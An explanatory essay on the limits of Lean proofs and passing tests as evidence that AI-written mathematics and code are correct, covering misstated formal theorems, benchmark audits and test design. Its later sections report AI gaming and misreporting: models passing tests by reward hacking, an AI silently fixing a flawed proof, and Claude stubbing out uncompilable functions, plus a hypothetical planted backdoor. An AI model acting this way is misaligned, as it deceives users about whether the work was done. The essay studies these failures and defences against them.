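A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but only a reader can confirm that the statement is the one somebody wanted proved. In the clearest example, Rute got Lean to accept the theorem 1 + 0 = 0 by redefining addition. Comparator now catches this trick, but Rute pointed out that comparing a submission with a trusted copy of the statement helps only if the copy is correct. Rute wanted people to write the copy independently of the solution, test it extensively and ideally inspect it in Lean's core language too.

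### Honest mistakes

Whoever writes the trusted copy can also make an honest mistake. On Xena, Buzzard gives a short Lean definition stating that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem is about positive numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include 0. The Lean statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the definition anyway, because it doesn't check whether the statement is true. In the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI can succeed by proving either a conjecture or its negation. If this statement had been a task there, an AI could have succeeded by disproving it in one line, without disproving Fermat's theorem.

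Lean's conventions create more traps of this kind. Every function in Lean must return a value, so 1/0 is 0, and subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0. This makes 2 − 3 equal to 0, so the harmless-looking rule a − b + b = a is false when a is 2 and b is 3.

If a misstatement makes a theorem false, people waiting for a proof often discover the error, because no proof will compile and eventually somebody asks why. A misstatement that makes the theorem too easy to prove is worse. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because there are no such primes. A formal theorem whose assumptions accidentally contradict each other is also true, because nothing can satisfy them, and the kernel will accept its proof.

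Buzzard's Fermat example is two lines long, and any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake. Other statements are too long to check so easily. Mathlib doesn't yet have all the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, so a proposed formal statement relies on more than 10,000 extra lines of code. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with its statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He considers the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

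That is better evidence than it may sound, but only against errors that would make the theorem false. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. But if the list included extra groups, or the code's definition of "simple" left out some simple groups, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than the real one and easier to prove.

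### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that more would follow, so the counts depend on the date. Two days later, the French news site Actu Alt Plus reported in *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) that the main result of 162 papers, or 22%, had passed Lean. By 12 November, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the papers, which would be about 325, came with some Lean code.

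Buzzard also says that 290 of OpenAI's theorems come with Lean code. He doesn't explain how this fits with the 45%. Perhaps several papers share a theorem, since OpenAI sorted the 722 papers into 372 families of related results.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is on Lech's conjecture, an inequality between the multiplicities of two related rings (a multiplicity is a number measuring how badly behaved a ring is at a point). The conjecture had been open since 1960, and OpenAI's paper answers it with no restriction on the rings' dimension. The main theorem in the Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this impressive in itself, but a reader who saw "Lech's conjecture" and "Lean" on the same web page could easily conclude that Lean had checked the conjecture. Another reader, theHigherGeometer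 (2026), believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

OpenAI never claimed otherwise. It published some Lean code alongside each of these papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished on the release date. He has no reason to think the remaining code would fail his tests. OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

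The gap between paper and code appeared again in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-spheres, which match the four-dimensional sphere topologically but differ from it in smooth structure. A single one disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but readers still have to rely on the written argument for that claim, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

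How much this matters for trust depends on who writes the formal statement. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how OpenAI used the same model to find the arguments for the ten results it announced in August, to help people write the manuscripts and to produce the Lean versions. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so users don't have to trust the model to have got them right. But unless someone else reads the formal statements, users still have to trust the model about what it proved.

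### When the question has several readings

Sometimes the original question is too vague to translate faithfully. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, often in a sentence or two. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI proof-search agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had written in Lean by then, and it settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. The agent unambiguously settled four of the seven. For two others, it proved only some of the parts or only a variant, so those problems are still open.

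The seventh, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The problem is roughly whether a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be divided into two sets that each have the same property. The density of a set is the value that the proportion of numbers up to N in the set approaches as N grows. For some sets, this proportion never settles on one value. The proportion of numbers that begin with the digit 1, for example, is about 5/9 when N is 199 or 1,999 but 1/9 when N is 999 or 9,999, and it keeps swinging between the two. The top of the swing is called the upper density and the bottom is called the lower density.

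| Reading of "density" in problem 741, part (i) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Exact density (the proportion settles down) | The agent proved the answer is no |
| Upper density | The agent proved the answer is yes |
| Lower density | Open |

A headline could accurately report that AI had proved Erdős right, proved him wrong or failed to solve the problem, depending on how the problem is read. A proof checker's kernel cannot determine which reading is correct.

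For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to settle such questions in advance. Where a problem allowed several readings, Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, picked the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest. They took 50 of their conjectures from *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind that invites people to report and fix incorrect statements. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. The kernel can't replace this sort of human check, which is much easier to do for 18 statements than for every theorem in 722 papers.

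### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down, and wrote out the whole result in Lean, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported the next day.

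Here too the theorem is easy to misread. The Clay problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements. In the first two, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. In the other two, a solution breaks down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force. OpenAI proved the last two, according to *NavierStokesAndEuler*, its repository for the Lean code. That solves the problem as the institute posed it, but it doesn't show that a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

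The dispute is about the relation between the Lean proof and the paper that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a successful Lean translation may give no assurance that the written proof is correct. Their first example uses the school-level fact that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof of this, based on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a Lean proof that compiled because it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had correctly accepted a proof, but not the one they had submitted. An AI instructed only to keep revising until Lean accepts the proof can satisfy that instruction by repairing a broken argument without mentioning it.

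Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the solution of an equation, together with its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of the given function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a pressure term by a single quantity, B. The Lean bound also involves A, which depends on how steeply the velocity changes, and it comes from a substantially different argument. The researchers make no claim about whether the written proof is right.

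Their first mismatch can be checked by hand, and the paper's version is correct. The equation is N φ = F on a two-dimensional torus, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and φ is the solution. F can be split into waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of the wave at frequency k falls at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Solving for φ weakens this decay by one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives weakens it by m more, which leaves |k|^−3. There are roughly r frequencies at distance r from zero, so the sum over all frequencies behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. Lean's version uses one more derivative than necessary, but the Lean proof still reaches the final theorem without the sharper bound.

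Bastounis and colleagues also have a formal result, which they summarize as faithful translation being harder than any computational problem. Suppose a textbook lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, picks one, called p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, no such smallest number exists and r is undefined. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the remark.

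Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can always tell whether the textbook's number n exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that for any computer program, one can construct a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The textbook's number then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can decide that in general, even if it could look up whether any given program halts on any given input. Bastounis and colleagues make the question harder without limit by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition.

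Their example is the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n, the smallest one without a solution, doesn't exist. But Lean defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers to be 0. A careless translation therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean verifies that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

The theorem is sound, but I'd be misplacing its weight to treat it as a verdict on ordinary translation.

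The result applies to a translator that must give a verdict on every possible text, including those with an undecidable question hidden in a definition. No human referee could do that either. A translator that may reply "first prove that this number exists" avoids the problem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that an AI will sometimes have to admit it doesn't know.

A bad translation of the proof does not weaken the theorem either. Bastounis and colleagues themselves write that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. If the formal statement is the right one, the equations break down as OpenAI proved, even if every page of the paper is wrong. OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalisations of the "results" in its papers. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but too strong if it includes every lemma.

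The complaint does matter to anyone who wants to use more of the paper than its conclusion. A Lean proof of a weaker statement doesn't help a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another problem. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods, and AI developers train models on them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

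Mistranslated statements are more serious than mistranslated proofs, and Bastounis and colleagues give an example. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The Lean community was not impressed. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly by asking other AI models.

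### Bugs outside the proof

Software has the same problem, but a program also has to run on a real machine. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original.

The round-trip theorem alone is a weak specification, because a compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. The proofs for lean-zip also cover the compression format, but a user who had seen only the round-trip theorem couldn't know that. Niels Voss gives a similar example in the discussion under Rute's post. A student who has to write a program that finds a prime larger than n can use a proof that such primes exist to produce a program that has the required type but loops forever.

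kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know that the code was verified and give up early, and had Claude attack the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of malformed inputs. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. It had found two bugs elsewhere.

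The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, and on a 64-bit machine that sum wraps around to a small number when n is close to 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, it reserves only 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read n bytes into that space. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It used the archive's declared file size without checking it, so a tiny archive with a declared file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

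More proof would have helped with the archive reader, but the runtime failure calls for a different remedy. The runtime was part of the trusted base, so every theorem about lean-zip depended on the unstated assumption that it worked.

This pattern is older than AI-written proofs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code, such as assumptions about how the network or the file system behaves. They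 then built a testing tool focused on those boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

In all these cases, verification worked well where people had applied it, and testers can also use it to see where to look. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI-written program that has been "proved correct" has reason to ask for the lists of theorems and assumptions, and then to test whatever falls outside them.

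### Proofs about the physical world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of assurance to what AI systems do in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does. Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, to develop the idea.

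Suppose engineers prove that an AI driver always stops a train before a barrier. A train moving at speed v whose brakes slow it at rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, that distance is 200 metres, so an AI that brakes 200 metres before the barrier meets the specification. On wet leaves the brakes slow the train by only 0.8 metres per second every second, so it needs 250 metres and hits the barrier, although the proof is still valid for the braking rate it assumed.

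Engineers deal with this by assuming the worst case. If they prove the same theorem for brakes that manage only 0.5, the AI must start braking 400 metres out. The guarantee then covers wet leaves, but the timetable is slower. This works because wet rails affect the train mostly by weakening its braking, which engineers can measure as a single number.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the dangers people worry about most are hard to rule out by formal proof. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. Proving that an AI won't help create a dangerous virus, for example, would require precise measurements of the starting conditions and a model of how molecules behave in living bodies, and nobody has a good enough model. Dickson doesn't deny that formal methods are useful for software and other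 well-understood systems.

This seems right about biology, though it leaves room for narrower guarantees. An engineer could prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a given list. The proof would cover only the software, and its value would depend on whether the list contains the dangerous sequences, which biologists would have to judge.

AI progress since 2024 has improved proof writing far more than world models. Proofs used to take so much work that nobody could have verified a large AI-controlled system, and now agents write millions of lines of proof in days. An AI can test proof attempts against a kernel thousands of times an hour, but somebody has to do experiments on cells to find out whether a model of a cell is accurate.

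Dickson's point about inspection also holds even if proofs become easier to produce. Someone who receives a proof about a program can run the checker on their own computer and confirm that the proof applies to the exact file they have. There is no equivalent check for a machine, so the buyer of a "provably safe" DNA synthesiser would need an inspector to confirm that the hardware matches the design in the proof. The inspector would also have to come back, because the owner could open the case the next day.

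## What does passing tests show about AI-written code?

Few programs come with a proof. Developers usually check a program by running it on inputs for which they already know the right output. The smallest check of this kind is a unit test, which calls one function on one input and compares the result with an expected value. Here is a Python function that should report whether a year is a leap year, followed by three unit tests:

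```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after dividing the year by 4, and each `assert` raises an error if the comparison after it is false. The tests sensibly cover an ordinary leap year, an ordinary non-leap year and a century year, which people tend to get wrong. All three pass, but the function is wrong. `is_leap(1900)` returns True, although 1900 was not a leap year, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

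### What 300 passes are worth

Suppose a fault appears on a fraction p of all inputs, and each test uses an input drawn at random, independently of the others. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on 1% of its inputs has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests drawn at random from those inputs, and a program that fails more often has a smaller chance. Statisticians say that 300 passes without a failure bound the failure rate near 1% at 95% confidence. This isn't the same as a 95% chance that the program is that good, which also depends on how good its author usually is. As a rule of thumb, n passes without a failure bound the rate near 3/n at the same confidence level, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests.

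The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The leap-year function is wrong for three of the 400 years from 1601 to 2000, so p is 0.75% for years drawn at random from that range, and 300 tests would miss the fault about one time in ten. If the tester draws years from 1901 to 2099, the function is always right, so no number of tests will reveal the fault. It wouldn't matter in a hotel's booking system, but it would in genealogy software.

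Random tests can miss faults that an attacker can trigger on purpose. The runtime bug that Claude found while attacking lean-zip appears only when a size is within 24 of 2⁶⁴. A random 64-bit number falls in that range about once in 800 quadrillion tries, but an attacker can write a file that hits it every time. An AI could also plant a fault that random tests would miss. For example, code that misbehaves only when the input contains a particular 16-character password would pass any realistic number of random tests.

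Developers usually choose test inputs where they expect trouble, not at random. This often finds more bugs per test but provides no formula for estimating the bugs that remain. Researchers have therefore measured directly how often code passes its tests but is still wrong.

### Measured gaps between passing and correct

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021, had fewer than ten tests per exercise on average. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which generates new inputs automatically and compares each program's output with a reference solution's. It gave each exercise about 80 times as many tests. With the extra tests, models' pass rates fell by up to 29%, and two open models that had trailed ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. Liu's team also found mistakes in about a tenth of HumanEval's reference solutions. The exercises are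 self-contained functions and the models are from 2023, so the drop is a poor guide to how today's agents perform in large projects.

SWE-bench uses resolved problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI gets a report and the code as it stood before the human repair, and has to write a patch, or code change, to fix the problem. SWE-bench then runs two sets of tests that the AI hasn't seen. One set failed before the human repair and passed after it. The other passed both before and after, so it catches patches that break something else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

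OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 problems, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, and most of the flawed problems had tests that reject correct code. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check three repairs, but the description covers only one. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362. But even if all of those were sound, 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, would be faulty.

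The audit also found passes that are weaker evidence of a model's ability than they seem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. For one of them, the tests needed a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. The patch may be perfectly good, but a user can infer little from it about how the model would handle a new problem, because the training data won't contain an earlier answer.

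OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. This time the reviewers also counted tasks whose tests are so lenient that an incomplete repair can pass. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put 4.1% of the tasks in this category, and human engineers put 9.4% there. Both figures may be too low, because the reviewers examined only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, partly from records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures. The figures also don't show how often a wrong patch actually passed.

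Somebody has to read passing code to learn how often it is good enough to use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports an experiment on this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They decided whether to accept each patch or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

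Maintainers are strict and don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. After this adjustment, the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests.

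The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The share with actual faults should therefore be smaller than half, unless the maintainers also missed many bugs, which is possible because they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

The experiment has other limits. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a patch after a review. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. METR also found signs that the gap was widening by about 10 points a year, but counting only the best model of each period reduces the trend to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, which is too uncertain to support any conclusion about newer models.

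In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The results probably differ because OpenAI looked at problems a strong model kept failing, where bad tests would be more common, while METR's sample was small and came from three projects.

### Who wrote the tests?

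The tests in SWE-bench came from people who were repairing their own software, but a developer who asks an AI for a new feature often gets both the code and its tests from the AI. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such tests are no longer independent evidence, because users now have to check both the code and whether the tests match what they wanted. An AI that has the leap-year rule wrong will write the faulty function above, and it may well add a test that `is_leap(1900)` is True, which the function will pass.

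Suppose an AI's code is wrong 10% of the time, half the time because of slips and half because it misunderstood the request. If someone else writes tests that catch 90% of both kinds of error, about 1% of the programs that pass are wrong. If the AI writes tests based on the same misunderstanding, they might still catch 90% of the slips but none of the misunderstandings, and nearly 6% of the programs that pass would be wrong. More tests of this kind would catch more slips, but over 5% of the programs that pass would still be wrong.

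The best-documented contrasting case is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of the model working at once. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

Bun's developers had already written a test suite in TypeScript. It didn't depend on the language Bun itself was written in, so it could also run on the new version. On Debian Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million comparisons. The expected answers recorded what the old program was supposed to do, so a misunderstanding by Claude could not have shaped them.

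Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and checked by hand that the tests were running. This check was justified because at an earlier stage, when the goal was to get the code to compile, Claude had replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner then changed the instructions for a second group of Claude copies, which reviewed every change. These reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. They found several serious memory bugs in code that had compiled.

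The new version passed the whole suite on all six platforms, and Sumner merged it on 14 May. By 8 July the developers knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. One occurred because a line the program needed was inside `debug_assert!`, a check that Rust leaves out of the version users run, so the developers' debugging version still worked. Another came from a placeholder value that reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

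Nineteen known regressions, all now fixed, is a small number for a program of this size, but it can't be turned into a failure rate because nobody knows how many are still undiscovered. The developers also looked for bugs through 11 rounds of AI security review and through fuzzing, which runs code on automatically generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

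*Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an AI-assisted review posted on GitHub two days after the merge, is more critical. michaellady objects that existing tests were the only standard of correct behaviour and that the developers changed some of them in the final 48 hours. Sumner's post suggests an innocent reason for one change. A test expected an error after 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory and read the input successfully. michaellady also counts 36 security problems reported in a follow-up audit. The old version may have had some of them too, since the port copied it so closely.

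As a remedy, michaellady proposes feeding the same inputs to the old and new programs and comparing the results. This is good advice for any code translation, because the old program supplies as many expected answers as needed. It doesn't help with new software, which has no old version to compare against.

### Code written to pass

Claude could read Bun's tests and kept revising the code until they passed. An AI in this position can pass the tests without doing the task, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

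METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring program, but the tasks may also have been harder. The true rates are probably higher, because when METR compared two ways of detecting hacks on an older model's runs, each missed cases that the other found.

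Misunderstanding doesn't always explain this behaviour. METR showed o3 one of its own hacking plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 said no every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. A one-week student project published by BlueDot Impact found the same on a similar task, where o3 hacked in all ten runs. The rate fell to three in ten when the student added a line threatening disqualification, though ten runs are too few to tell how reliable this is.

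Counting hacks by hand takes judgment, because a clever shortcut and a cheat can look alike. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid this problem by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. In one exercise, they changed an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the AI to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests looked wrong. A solution that follows the written task can't pass these tests, so every pass is a cheat.

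Two later sources use similar tests. *aleval* tested six models from 2026 on 103 impossible exercises. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records Anthropic's own results on impossible coding problems. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

| Source and task | Model | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, real software projects | GPT-5 | 76% |
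| Zhong and colleagues, short exercises | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| *aleval*, short exercises | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% |
| *aleval*, short exercises | GPT-5.4 | 80.6% |
| *aleval*, short exercises | Grok 4.20 | 4.9% |
| *aleval*, short exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.9% |
| *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic's coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0%, or 37.5% with an instruction not to hack |
| *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic's coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%, or 20.0% with the instruction |

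Claude Opus 4.6 appears twice in these figures, with hacking rates of 3.9% and 45.0%. The rate evidently depends on the set-up at least as much as on the model, so none of these figures measures a model's general tendency to cheat. Wording alone can change the rate. On another set of short exercises, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by replacing a loose instruction with a strict one, but o3's rate was still 33% after the same change. Allowing the AI to end the task by asking for human intervention also helped. On one set of software tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

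Some of the passes may come from honest confusion about whether to follow the tests or the description when they conflict. In *aleval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 always admitted what they had done, which the experimenters take as a sign that the models had misunderstood the task. NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. That definition is more useful for deciding what a pass is worth, because code that does the wrong thing is just as bad when it comes from a misunderstanding.

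These rates also don't carry over directly to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Their effect there depends on how often the AI gets stuck. Suppose it cheats on half of the tasks it can't solve, and cheating always works. If it can solve 80 tasks out of 100, it passes 90, and 11% of the passes are false. If the tasks are harder and it can solve only 20, it passes 60, and two thirds of the passes are false. Passing the same tests is therefore much weaker evidence on hard tasks, where users most want help.

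### Tests that are harder to fool

The simplest defence is to hide the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that this reduced cheating to near zero, since an AI can't tailor its code to tests it hasn't seen. It also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, because tests contain information about what the user wants, as the `get_annotation` case shows. Making the tests readable but not editable preserved the scores on the original tasks and stopped models from cheating by editing the tests, though they could still cheat in other ways. A user can also show the AI some of the tests and keep the rest back. If the code passes the visible tests but fails many of the hidden ones, the visible passes are suspect.

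Hidden tests become less useful with repeated use, because an AI learns a little about them each time it submits code and sees the result. Thirty pass-or-fail results can in principle distinguish about a billion possibilities. Tests can also leak through training data. SWE-bench doesn't show its tests to the models, but the tests and the human-written fixes are public, which is how GPT-5.2 could know about `edit_only`.

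Property-based testing replaces the fixed list of tests with a rule that should hold for every input. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made it popular with QuickCheck, a tool they released in 2000. The user writes the rule, and the tool searches for an input that breaks it by generating inputs at random. When it finds one, it tries to simplify that input so that the user gets a small example to look at.

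For leap years, one such rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The faulty function counts 100 whatever the starting year, so the first random test exposes it. Testing a single random year would have exposed it less than 1% of the time. The AI has no expected answers to copy, and the inputs are new on every run. The sampling bound is also valid here for inputs drawn the way the tool draws them.

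But the rule is a specification, and it can be too weak. A function that wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year and 1904 as an ordinary one, and repeated both errors every 400 years, would still count 97 leap years in every 400 years. Fuzzing usually relies on an even weaker rule, that the program must not crash. This rule is easy to state for any program, but a program can satisfy it and still get every answer wrong.

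Mutation testing, an idea from the 1970s, checks the tests instead of the code. A tool makes small deliberate changes to a program and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. A mutant that survives shows a kind of mistake that the tests would miss. The correct leap-year function returns

```
year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
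```

Removing `or year % 400 == 0` makes 2000 an ordinary year, so the third test fails and kills that mutant. Removing the whole part in brackets, along with the `and`, gives the faulty function from the start of this section, which passes all three tests. Because this mutant survives, the developer knows to add a test for a year like 1900.

The share of mutants that survive is a rough estimate of the tests' false acceptance rate for small mistakes. It is only rough because some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. A user can therefore check how thorough an AI's tests are without taking the AI's word for it. But mutation testing can't show whether the tests' expected answers are right. Tests can kill every mutant and still wrongly require the program to treat 1900 as a leap year. Someone who knows what the program is for has to write or check the expected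 answers.

All of these methods fail if the AI can interfere with the program that runs the tests, so the tests have to run somewhere the AI can't reach, such as the separate container in which Adamczewski and Bloom check submitted proofs.

### Programs that check mathematical objects

Some programs check a mathematical object instead of another program. Such a check can be complete, with no sampling, as it was for the Jacobian counterexample. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two benchmarks of unsolved problems that rely on verifiers of this kind, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems. HorizonMath has 101 problems, which ask for an exact formula for a number, a better solution to an optimisation problem, or an object that may not exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems from working mathematicians, and its makers wrote a separate verifier for each.

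Some verifiers give only a partial check. HorizonMath's numerical test cannot prove a formula right, however close the agreement. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with 262,537,412,640,768,744 to about 30 significant digits, but it isn't a whole number. A check to 25 digits would accept the false claim that the two are equal, and a check to 35 digits would reject it. Checking more digits makes chance agreement rarer, but no finite number of digits rules it out. HorizonMath therefore describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven". FrontierMath: Open Problems also allows verifiers that provide strong numerical evidence without a full proof.

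A verifier is a program, so it can contain mistakes. The verifiers for the two problems that FrontierMath: Open Problems withdrew in July 2026 could miss correct solutions, just as a test that requires the name `get_annotation` can reject correct code. A user who doubts an accepted object can check it again with a different program, but may never learn that a rejected one was correct.

A verifier also can't confirm that no suitable object exists. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. When every AI fails on a problem, the verifier can't show whether the problem is too hard or has no solution.

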